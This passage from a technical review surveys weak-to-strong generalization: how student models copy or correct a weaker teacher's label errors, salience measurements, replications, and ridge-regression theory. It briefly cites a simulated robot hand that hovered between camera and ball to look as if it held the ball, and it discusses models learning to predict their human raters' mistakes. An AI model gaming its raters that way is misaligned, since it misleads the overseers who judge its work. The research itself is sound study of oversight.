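| Cats and dogs | 9% / 20% / 29% | 92.0 / 85.4 / 82.0 | 92.3 / 88.8 / 82.7 |

Patterned errors sometimes do less damage than random ones, and on CIFAR-100 they did much less. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because raters confuse one mammal with another but rarely with a vehicle, so most of the boundaries between classes stay intact. With only two classes, there is a single boundary, and the raters' mistakes concentrate around it. On PatchCamelyon, which has two classes, raising the error rate from 10% to 23% lowered performance by 6.4 points with simulated rater errors and by 1 point with random ones.

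Comparing each network's accuracy with its raters' gives a rough idea of how much the network learned beyond its labels. On cats and dogs, the raters were right 71% of the time at the highest noise level, and the network trained on their labels scored 82%. On CIFAR-100, the network did worse than its raters at every noise level, scoring 58.8% at the lowest, where the raters scored 75%. A network trained on patterned errors can therefore be more accurate than its labels, but not reliably.

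Methods designed for noisy labels also helped much less with the raters' errors. On CIFAR-10 with a 19% error rate, one of them, MentorMix, raised accuracy by 5 points, compared with 14 points when the errors were random. Many of these methods look for labels to which the model assigns low probability. Szczecina and colleagues found that self-supervised pretraining improves this kind of detection under artificial noise, by 4 to 7 points on average on two standard measures. But a model that has learned the labeller's pattern of errors will assign high probability to the wrong labels.

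Gu and colleagues got better results by adding information from outside the noisy labels. They trained a small model to predict the true label from the image, the noisy label and facts about the rater, such as its past accuracy. This required correct labels for 10% of the images. On CIFAR-10 with 48% of the labels wrong, their method reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training that had access to the same correct labels. The method would be difficult to use in weak-to-strong training, which is meant for tasks where nobody can supply correct labels.

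### Errors that a student can imitate

A single teacher model is more consistent than a pool of raters. In an appendix to their weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues varied how easily the student could imitate its teacher's errors while keeping the number of errors the same.

They began with linear probes on a language model's representations of SciQ, a set of science questions. Each teacher probe used only the first k numbers of the representation, while the student probe used all of them, so the student could reproduce any teacher exactly. The teachers trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

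| Source of the wrong labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A teacher that the student can copy exactly | Little improvement over the teacher |
| Random flips, with the same share of wrong labels | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A copyable teacher, with random flips added | Close to the teacher's accuracy before the flips |

In the first case, the student agreed with the teacher considerably more often than the teacher was right. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right, so the extra agreement came from shared mistakes. The third case separates the two kinds of error most clearly, because the student repeated the teacher's own mistakes but not the random errors.

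It also suggests why adding random noise does not correct a teacher's bias. When Burns and colleagues added noise to weak labels in their ordinary fine-tuning experiments, the strong models imitated the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but did not become more accurate. Noise weakens the pattern without changing which answer is most common for each kind of question.

They then fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels with the same error rate. In one set the errors fell on random questions, in another on the longest, and in another on the shortest. In two more, the errors fell either on the questions about which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident, or on those it answered correctly with the most confidence. The PGR, the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes, varied greatly between these sets.

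Students also learned some kinds of errors sooner than others. They often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with a real weak model's errors they often improved first and later began to learn the errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them much sooner. Length is easy to detect in a text, so this case resembles the blurred dogs example, and it leaves little time for early stopping to help. Memorizing errors late protects a model, but this protection depends on the errors having no simple description.

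In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made the weak model trivial to imitate. They ended every prompt with a sentence that stated the weak model's answer and asked for the student's opinion, so the student could fit the training labels just by repeating that answer. The student's average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. They also added a loss term that encourages the student to make confident predictions even when these contradict the weak model. This raised the PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks but only to 0.046 on average here, although it helped on several tasks.

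This experiment is an artificial extreme. A real teacher's answers do not appear in the prompt, and a student would have to work out when the teacher errs. But the experiment shows that a strong pretrained model with good knowledge of the task will still copy its training labels if copying is easy enough. The model had the same knowledge in both versions of the task, so knowledge alone cannot determine whether the student surpasses its teacher.

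### A dispute about what the noise results predict

These findings became part of an argument about AI risk in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir. Doomimir argues that people will make mistakes when they rate an AI system's behaviour, and that training on their ratings favours a system that models the raters over one that acquires the intended values. Simplicia replies that networks can learn MNIST with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any other. She asks why biased human ratings should then cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss of performance, though she says this evidence may not apply. The dialogue ends before Doomimir can answer, but its readers continued the argument.

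Critics of Simplicia's inference cited a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that human raters err in regular and predictable ways. If so, the model that best predicts their ratings also predicts their errors. The critics pointed out that in the experiment by Rolnick and colleagues, the correct label was never less common than a wrong one, and accuracy collapsed when the two were tied. They concluded that a network learns whichever label is most common, so it would learn the wrong answer wherever raters usually give it.

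That conclusion holds for the experiment, but Rolnick and colleagues did not test beyond the tie. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 labels that were mostly shifted, it learned the wrong classes.

Yudkowsky's claim concerns errors that can be predicted from the input, such as those of a rater who prefers any answer that sounds confident. Simplicia's defenders answered that mislabelling a digit as one particular other digit some of the time is also a simple, regular error, and that it hardly reduced accuracy until the wrong label became as common as the correct one. That is a different kind of regularity, because the rate of the error is easy to describe but nobody could predict from the image which labels would be wrong.

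Accuracy can also fail to reveal that a network has learned the label errors. If 20% of the 1s are labeled 7, a well-trained network should give "7" a probability of about 20% for each 1. It still scores almost 100%, because accuracy counts only the most probable answer. But a system that samples its answers from the predicted probabilities, as language models often do, would answer "7" for about 20% of the 1s.

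If networks follow the most common label, accuracy should stay flat until a wrong label becomes as common as the correct one. On ImageNet, accuracy instead fell steadily as noise increased, most likely because there was too little data to average out the random errors. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger training sets made up for the noise, and accuracy did stay flat when they simulated infinite batches. The decline therefore gives no reason to doubt that networks follow the majority label.

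The defenders' other evidence was that, with a fixed weak teacher, stronger students keep getting better. One critic tried to estimate from Burns and colleagues' graphs how much the teacher's mistakes still limit the students' accuracy. If the teacher is right on 60% of questions, and the student agrees with it on 90% of those and 70% of the rest, then out of all questions, the student gets 6% wrong that the teacher got right and repeats the teacher's wrong answer on 28%. The critic attributed all 28 points to learning the teacher's errors.

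That is too much, because some questions are hard for both models. If a student trained on true labels would still miss 30% of the questions that the teacher missed, 12 of the 28 points would remain even with perfect supervision. The calculation requires the actual percentage, which the graphs of agreement do not show. The defenders could add that stronger students agreed less often with the teacher's mistakes, which the critics' account does not obviously predict. But these students were poor at imitating their teachers, and the appendix shows what happens when imitation is easy. For the dispute about human raters, the appendix is better evidence than the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, and it supports the critics.

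Some took a middle position, expecting that performance would probably level off as the student gets stronger, but need never fall if training stops at the right moment. This assumes that the student learns the task before the errors. That was often true of a weak model's errors, but much less often of errors on the longest questions. Choosing when to stop also requires some trustworthy labels, either for the task itself or for a similar one.

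The two sides disagreed most directly about pretraining. The critics cited a simulated robot hand, trained on human ratings, that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Simplicia's side replied that this system had learned from ratings alone, while language models get most of their abilities from pretraining and need only a small adjustment after that. The critics answered that a model pretrained on the internet has learned a lot about how people think, so it should be better at predicting human errors.

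Both effects are plausible, since pretraining can strengthen both the direction for the animal and the direction for the blur. Burns and colleagues think their own experiments may be too optimistic for this reason. Their student models may have had no ready-made features for imitating a small language model, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour well, including human supervisors' mistakes.

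## Concept salience in weak-to-strong experiments

The synthetic labellers in the last section made errors that were either random or very easy to copy. A real teacher model's errors are neither, and Burns and colleagues based their claim about salience on experiments with real teachers.

### Results on three kinds of task

The experiments used base models (pretrained, with no further training) from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. For the language tasks, the teacher was trained on one half of each dataset and the student on the other.

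"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested models on three kinds of task: yes-or-no questions made from 22 public language datasets, chess puzzles where the model has to write the best next move, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Reward modelling matters for safety because developers train chatbots on these predictions.

| Task | Performance gap recovered (PGR) | Effect of a larger student |
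|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little benefit |

These results do not establish that the answers to language questions are salient and human preferences are not, because the training also differed between tasks. On the language tasks, students learned from the teacher's probabilities and stopped training according to their accuracy on held-out teacher labels. On chess, they trained on the teacher's single most likely move for five epochs, without early stopping. Burns and colleagues list the difference between language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

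The chess results also fit poorly with a simple version of the salience claim. Larger models solved more puzzles without any fine-tuning, so some of their skill was already accessible. Yet some students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning, so training on the weak labels suppressed some of that skill.

On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues also tried increasing the model size in small steps. They trained a model slightly larger than the teacher on the teacher's labels, used it to label puzzles for a larger one, and repeated this up to the final student. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. In early tests, the same method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

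### Learning the teacher's errors

When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training, as happens in networks trained on noisy image labels. But the cause must be different, because the fall often began well before the end of the first epoch. The student had seen each example at most once by then, so it could not have lost accuracy by training repeatedly on the same wrong labels. The student must have been learning a pattern in the teacher's errors that carries over to new examples.

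To measure the harm from training too long, Burns and colleagues used the true test labels to find the best point to stop. On language tasks, stopping at that point gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) about 0.15 higher than training to the end, and 0.10 higher than using the teacher's labels to choose when to stop. On reward modelling the gain was about 0.05. These gains are upper limits for early stopping, because finding the best point requires true labels.

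Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they copied some of the teachers' mistakes. But larger students copied fewer of them, even though they have more capacity to fit the labels. Part of this trend is expected, because a student close to its teacher in size would make many of the same mistakes even if it trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may also have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data are limited.

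The most effective remedy on language tasks was the confidence loss, which the last section mentioned. It replaces the teacher's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the student gives it 0.9, and α is 0.75, the highest value in the experiments. The target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training barely changes the student's answer. The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training so that the student can first learn the task from the teacher's labels.

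With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it slightly lowered the PGR of smaller students. Like ELR, the method for noisy image labels that holds a network to its earlier predictions, the confidence loss works only if the model's own early answers are better than the labels it disagrees with. Its success therefore suggests that the largest students already leaned towards the right answers.

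In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues found no benefit from several other techniques in the noisy-label literature: a loss function designed for label noise, stronger weight penalties, dropout, LoRA, and training a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole model. Keeping only the labels about which the teacher was most confident helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not at 70% to 80%. Most of these techniques limit how closely a model can fit scattered errors, so their failure is further evidence that the students' main problem was a learnable pattern in the errors.

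### What probes found before and after training

To study salience, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the student's final activations for some of the language tasks. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

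The probe on the base model scored 10 points lower than fine-tuning with the same kind of labels, so the base model did not represent the right answers fully linearly. Fine-tuning the model on the teacher's faulty labels before probing raised the probe's score by 6 points. This probe was also clearly more accurate than the weakly trained student, so the student's representation contained better answers than its output layer gave. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same gap in image classifiers that relied on backgrounds.

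These figures are consistent with two interpretations of the salience claim. The first is that the concept must already be easy to pick out before weak-to-strong training begins, and the weak labels only indicate which concept to learn. The second is that salience is partly a result of the training, because weak labels make the true concept easier to pick out. We can predict a student's success by examining the base model only if the first interpretation is right.

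Both readings can be true of the same student, since weak labels could strengthen a feature that pretraining had already made fairly prominent and fail to strengthen one that it had not. Linear probes on frozen activations showed the same general trends as fine-tuned students, which supports the precondition reading, but fine-tuning gave better results. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the extra accuracy to feature learning, meaning changes in the representation itself.

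The probe experiment does not show that the labels caused the 6-point gain, because fine-tuning also exposed the model to thousands of texts from the task. A control with random labels, or with labels for some other property of the same texts, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the texts. Burns and colleagues tried to make the reward modelling task more salient by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without the preference labels. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even when they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

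*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also tested whether models could do seven language tasks without fine-tuning, given only five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Most models did badly, but the largest ones came close to their fine-tuned accuracy on many tasks. By this measure, the tasks were more salient to larger models, which also had higher PGRs. This is weak evidence that salience and PGR are linked, because almost every ability improves with model size.

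### A student that had never seen class labels

Language models may do well as students because their pretraining text already contains people's answers to similar questions. To rule this out, Burns and colleagues ran a test with images. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the students were linear probes on DINO, a self-supervised model trained without class labels. The probes were trained on 40,000 ImageNet photographs labelled by AlexNet and tested on another 10,000.

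| Student's network | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so a student does not need to have been pretrained on the answers. The test is both a weak-to-strong experiment and a case of linear probing with instance-dependent label noise.

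ViT-B/8, the better representation, produced the more accurate student but a lower performance gap recovered (PGR), because it raised the ceiling by 11 points and the student's accuracy by only 3.5. If we measure salience by probe accuracy on true labels, greater salience went with higher student accuracy but lower PGR. Two networks cannot establish a trend, but researchers' conclusions about salience can reverse depending on which of these two outcomes they choose.

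### A replication on open models

In 2024, the research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with public models. It used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. On four of the 25 datasets, all the models were almost perfect, which left no gap to measure. The PGR was positive on the other 21.

The group interpreted salience as a Bayesian prior. The teacher's labels are better evidence for the teacher's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student's prior strongly favors the truth. This explains why accuracy can rise and then fall as the student sees more labels. Suppose the truth matches 80% of the teacher's labels and an imitation of the teacher matches 90%. Encoding each label then takes about 0.72 bits for a model that predicts the truth and 0.47 bits for one that imitates the teacher. If specifying the imitation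 takes 500 more bits than specifying the truth, the imitation becomes the better explanation after about 2,000 labels.

The prior also suggested ways to improve the training, and most of them failed:

- **Relabelling by the student.** A trained student labelled its own training set, and a fresh copy trained on those labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.
- **Other loss functions.** The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.135). Two other losses were no better.
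- **Probes on the student's activations.** The team used logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour method that gives each text the average teacher label of the 50 most similar texts. As classifiers, both did poorly on many datasets.
- **Filtering and correcting labels.** Dropping the 10% of labels that a probe most disagreed with gave worse results than ordinary weak-to-strong training, and so did replacing all the labels with a probe's predictions.

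The nearest-neighbour result is the most informative for the geometric account of noisy labels. With image labels, averaging over neighbours removes random errors by majority vote, and a larger group makes the majority more reliable. In the weak-to-strong experiments, accuracy on most datasets fell steadily as the number of neighbours grew. Either the teacher makes the same mistakes on similar texts, or similar activations reflect topic and wording more than the right answer. Either way, the true answers are not the dominant structure in the representation, although the fine-tuned student still improved on its teacher.

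EleutherAI concluded that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. The failure of a few alternatives is weak evidence for that, and results from Burns and colleagues suggest that the confidence loss becomes much more useful with larger students. EleutherAI also noted this limitation.

### A few good labels or many weak ones

Developers can often afford some correct labels, and the number a model needs is one measure of salience. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, set hypothetical prices of one dollar for a correct label and ten cents for a weak one. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on weak labels from the small Qwen model and then on correct labels, looking for the best way to split each budget between the two. The table gives average accuracy on three datasets of questions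 about everyday situations.

| Budget | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

With a very small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels. With a medium budget, a mixture worked best, and at $257 about half of the money went to weak labels. Once the budget covered a few thousand correct labels, adding weak ones didn't help. Weak labels are therefore most useful for getting the student started, which fits the idea that they indicate a task the student can largely do already.

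Mallen and Belrose added two examples to each prompt to make the task more salient, and gained up to 5 points. It made little difference whether the labels on those examples were correct. This suggests the examples helped by showing the model what kind of question to answer, though Mallen and Belrose did not measure whether the examples changed how salient the answers were in the model's activations.

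The results also suggest that the training brought out existing knowledge more than it taught anything new, because a few dozen or a few hundred examples improved answers to questions on unrelated subjects. Larger models needed fewer examples. On a broad set of exam questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten labels. Its developers had already trained it to answer questions, however, so it is not a fair comparison with a base model.

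### Measuring salience before training

None of these experiments measured salience in advance and checked whether it predicted the result. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It took 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from successive points in pretraining and trained each as a student on 4,000 weak labels from a model of about 1 billion parameters. The tasks were to predict which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful.

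The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their teacher. Accuracy then climbed and eventually levelled off. Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on each copy's final layer with true labels, and measured how closely the probes' accuracy tracked that of the weakly trained students. They did the same with each copy's evaluation loss, a general measure of language model quality. The table covers the first 50 copies of each model. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, and the rank correlation compares only the order of the copies.

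| Student and task | R²: probe / loss | Rank correlation: probe / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 / 0.37 | 0.60 / −0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 / 0.26 | 0.76 / −0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.66 / −0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 / 0.35 | 0.39 / −0.47 |

The loss correlations are negative because a lower loss means a better model. Probe accuracy was clearly the better predictor for Pythia. For OLMo, probe accuracy and loss had almost the same R² on helpfulness, and loss ranked the copies slightly better on harmlessness.

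This is the most direct evidence that salience before training predicts success, but much of the correlation could come from the contrast between untrained and trained copies. The first 50 copies include nearly untrained models, which do badly on every measure. A stricter test would be whether probes can identify the better students among copies on the plateau.

The students may also have been too similar to the probes. Yao and colleagues describe each student's classifier as a linear layer on a frozen model, but they also mention fine-tuning. If the model was frozen, the probe and student were nearly the same classifier trained on different labels, so some correlation between them was almost inevitable.

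Finally, they predicted the student's accuracy, not its PGR. Suppose a teacher scores 60%. One copy has a ceiling of 66% and scores 63% as a student, and a later copy has a ceiling of 76% and scores 68%. Both have a PGR of 0.5. Probe accuracy would correctly predict that the later student scores higher, but that student is no better at overcoming its teacher's errors relative to its ceiling. In the DINO test, accuracy and PGR moved in opposite directions.

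### Do teacher and student make the same mistakes?

A different measurement before training compares the student with its particular teacher. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

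Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions are expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them if their errors are independent. If the models instead agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities, not just their final answers.

Across 12 teacher-student pairs and 15 language tasks, students improved more when they were less similar to their teacher before training (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain from a much more accurate teacher. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation.

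A probe tests how well the student represents the truth, regardless of the teacher. Similarity doesn't measure salience, but it indicates whether the student would make the teacher's mistakes anyway. If so, the student has no better answer to give. Otherwise, it has to learn an unfamiliar pattern to copy the mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also questioned whether bringing out the student's own knowledge is the whole story. On average, students scored 75.1% before training, teachers 79.2%, trained students 82.5% and students trained on true labels 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. They then divided the test questions according to which models answered correctly:

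- Where the teacher was wrong and the model trained on true labels was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time.
- Where the teacher was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time.

They attribute the second figure to knowledge that the student took from its teacher. On this view, the usual ceiling is too low, because a student that combined both sources perfectly would score 89.2%. However, a second ceiling model, trained on the same true labels with a different random seed, would also get some of those questions right by luck. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the 42.2% came from the teacher. The 71.9% is easier to interpret because the teacher answered those questions wrong, and it supports the view that students draw on what they already know.

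### When another concept is more salient

Some methods use no labels for the task, so the outcome depends almost entirely on which concept is most salient, meaning easiest for the model to pick out. Experiments with these methods can therefore show what happens when that concept is the wrong one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests several of them on Llama 3.1 8B, along with methods that train on easy labelled questions and are meant to generalize to hard ones.

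One dataset contained political statements, and the prompt asked either whether each statement was true or which side it favoured. Most methods classified the statements by political leaning whichever question the prompt asked. They also tended to detect toxicity in comments from a news site even when the prompt asked about something else. Accuracy on maths problems fell when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, although the character was no more likely to be right than wrong.

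These experiments support the view that salience is relative. The model could represent whether a statement was true, but that did not help when political leaning was easier to find. However, these were not weak-to-strong experiments, and a teacher's labels would have given the models more guidance.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a different kind of failure. A method without labels did no better than guessing at which of two poems was "better", when the better poem was always the one that contained the word "sun". The paper attributes this to a lack of salience. Yet a particular word is among the easiest things to detect in a text, and a linear probe would probably find it with few labels. The model lacked any link between the word and the quality of a poem. A weak teacher's labels could supply that link, so weak-to-strong training could still work for a concept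 that is "not salient" in this sense.

### Methods that start from the student's own answers

More recent methods reach much higher PGRs by using the student's existing answers. Wen and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Their team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. This undermines EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training brings out nearly everything the student knows, at least for this kind of task.

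One of the agents' methods keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's own representation, judged partly by whether similar examples have the same label. It reached a PGR of 0.75. EleutherAI's filters used the same principle without success, but they removed only about 10% of the labels and were tested on different datasets and models.

Where these methods failed, the student's own answers were usually poor. Wen and colleagues transferred two methods from chat preferences to checking maths and code. One worked on both. The other, which relied heavily on the student's answers before training, worked on maths but failed on code, where those answers were much less accurate. The team traced their failed trial on a production model to the base model, whose preferences between replies were too weak to correct the teacher's labels.

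This is good evidence that these particular methods need the concept to be salient, since they use the student's initial answers as input and can hardly succeed if those answers are bad. It is weaker evidence about ordinary weak-to-strong training. Wen and colleagues also suspect that the production model knew more than their single-word test showed, and that letting it reason first might have revealed a stronger preference.

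### Why future students may differ

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic, partly because future models will probably represent human mistakes well. Imitating a human supervisor could then be as salient to the model as the truth. Larger students copied fewer errors in the experiments, but this might not hold with human supervisors, because a larger model would also be better at predicting their errors.

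Replacing human supervisors with AI models may not avoid the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even after adjusting for accuracy. If this trend continues, a student will less often have a better answer where its teacher is wrong.

The other concern is that pretraining data may contain the answers. The GPT-4 models' pretraining data included chess games by strong players, and it almost certainly included simple science questions like those in one of the datasets. People often write about such subjects, which may be why language models represent them so clearly. Nobody has written down the answers to questions that are beyond human ability, so a future model's knowledge of them may be harder to bring out. In the DINO test, a student succeeded without having seen labelled answers, but the task was recognizing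 objects in photographs, which AlexNet already did fairly well.

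## When a student corrects its teacher: the mathematics

Averaging over many labels removes random errors, but a teacher model repeats its mistakes, so averaging alone cannot explain why students outperform their teachers. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) adapts the ridge regression argument for linear probes by replacing the random noise with the teacher's error.

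### Which errors survive

In the theory, the teacher and the student are both linear models on frozen representations. The teacher trains on true labels and then labels n new inputs for the student. A ceiling model uses the student's representation but trains on the true labels of those n inputs, which form the vector y.

The principal part of a representation consists of the directions that we can measure accurately from a sample of realistic size. In practice, these are mostly the directions with the largest variance. A model can also use the remaining weak directions to fit its training labels, but what it learns in them hardly affects its predictions for new inputs.

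Let K be the n × n matrix of inner products between the principal parts of the inputs' representations. A scaled projection then describes what a model can learn and apply to new inputs:

P = (K/n) [K/n + (β + γ)I]⁻¹

Here β is the ridge penalty and γ is a built-in penalty that comes from the weak directions. Along a direction where K/n has eigenvalue λ, the model keeps a share λ/(λ + β + γ) of the labels, as in ordinary ridge regression. With P_w for the weak teacher and P_s for the strong student, the main result follows in four steps:

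1. The teacher's answers on the student's inputs are close to P_w y, so its error is (I − P_w)y.
2. The student learns the part of those answers that its own principal directions can express, which is P_s P_w y.
3. The ceiling model learns P_s y from the true labels.
4. The ceiling and the student therefore differ by P_s y − P_s P_w y = P_s(I − P_w)y.

Averaging the square of this difference over the inputs gives the student's shortfall:

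shortfall = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y/√n‖²

Xue and colleagues proved that the formula holds up to an error that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. If the ceiling model is almost perfect, the shortfall is nearly all of the student's error. The student repeats its teacher's mistakes only as far as its principal directions can express them.

A small example shows how this relates to salience. Suppose the true score of a film review is 0.8a + 0.6b, where a measures its wording and b its tone. The two are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The teacher notices only the wording, so it answers 0.8a, with an average squared error of 0.36. Now compare two students whose representations both contain the true score exactly:

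| Student's strong directions | Linear probe with true labels | Student's answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | Exact | 0.64 × true score | 0.13 |
| Wording and tone separately | Exact | 0.8a | 0.36 |

The teacher's labels contain no information about tone. The first student still improves on them, because it can't use wording without also using tone. The second student imitates the teacher perfectly. Both students would have the same linear probe accuracy, so that accuracy doesn't measure the property that matters here, which is whether the student also has a direction for the teacher's version of the task.

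### Fitting the labels and still correcting them

In an example from Xue and colleagues, the true label y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher's representation mixes it with independent noise z of the same variance:

q = √η y + √(1 − η) z

The signal strength η lies between 0 and 1. The student's representation contains y itself. Both models also have a very large number of weak, random coordinates.

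With η = 0.6, the teacher's best answer is √0.6 q, or 0.6y + 0.49z. It misses the true label by 0.4y − 0.49z, which gives an average squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student's only principal direction is y, so on new inputs it keeps 0.6y and drops the 0.49z term. Its error is then 0.4y, and its squared error is 0.16.

The student's output is about 0.6 times the true label, so it almost always has the right sign, while the teacher's output has the right sign about 78% of the time. The PGR is therefore close to 1 if we measure it by how often the sign is right, compared with 0.6 if we measure it by squared error.

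Yet the student uses the weak random coordinates to fit the teacher's training labels almost perfectly, including the 0.49z. This is benign overfitting, with a teacher's errors in place of random ones. The proof requires the number of coordinates to be much larger than the square of the number of training inputs, so each input has a direction it barely shares with the others. The student can fit each input's noise along that direction without changing its predictions for other inputs.

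The correction disappears if the student also represents z. The table extends the example to students that fit different shares of the noise on new inputs.

| Share of z that the student fits | Squared error | PGR by squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| All | 0.40 | 0 |

If z stands for a habit such as preferring long answers, a student with a strong direction for length will copy the habit. This is the mathematical form of the worry that future models will represent human mistakes well.

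In the first row, the student's gain of 0.24 equals its average squared disagreement with the teacher on new inputs. Charikar and colleagues (2024) found more generally that gain increases with disagreement, though Xue and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes a high-quality student representation. Disagreement is easy to measure without true labels, but it indicates improvement only if that assumption holds, because a poor student also disagrees with its teacher.

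### Predicting a student's error without labels

The shortfall depends on the true labels, which are missing in the situations that weak-to-strong training is meant for. Xue and colleagues therefore use an upper bound:

shortfall ≤ C ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖²

C is the average squared label, and the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The norm describes the worst possible task for a given teacher and student, and researchers can compute it from the two models' representations alone. The team tested whether the norm predicts the student's error in three settings, each with one student and many teachers. The tests involved 52 language models and 150 small transformers trained on molecules.

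| Student | Teachers | Tasks | What the student trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three physical properties of molecules | A linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Two datasets of moral judgements | A linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | All weights |

In all three settings, students made more errors when the norm was larger, and Xue and colleagues describe the rank correlations as strong. For Qwen-7B, they tried 98 combinations of settings for calculating the norm on each dataset and reported the best result. Even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6, so the relationship is not just a result of tuning.

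This third setting goes beyond the theory, because full fine-tuning leaves no fixed representation to analyse. The team used the pretrained models' activations instead. Among the teachers with smaller activations, activation size predicted the student's error poorly, but the norm still predicted it well. Size was sometimes misleading in the molecule tests too, where some small teachers with more pretraining produced better students than larger teachers did.

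These results support the theory's account of the teacher, but they are weaker evidence about salience in the student. Each comparison held the student fixed, so part of the correlation may reflect that better teachers produce better students. The norm also has the same value whether the labels concern honesty or grammar, while salience is specific to a concept. Xue and colleagues suggest that later work could calculate the norm from the parts of a representation that relate to one topic.

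### When a teacher's error acts like random noise

Teachers can also err because they learned from noisy labels, even if their features are good enough for the task. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyse this case for linear models without a penalty. The teacher uses d_w directions and trains on n labels with noise of variance σ². The student uses d_s directions and trains on N answers from the teacher. The two models share d_both directions, and the variance of their predictions, meaning the error due to label noise, is:

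teacher's variance = σ² d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student's variance = σ² [d_both + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_both)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The student inherits all of the teacher's variance in the directions they share, but only a fraction d_s/N of the variance in the teacher's other directions. This is the k/n ratio from the argument about linear probes, where a model that fits k directions absorbs about k/n of random label noise.

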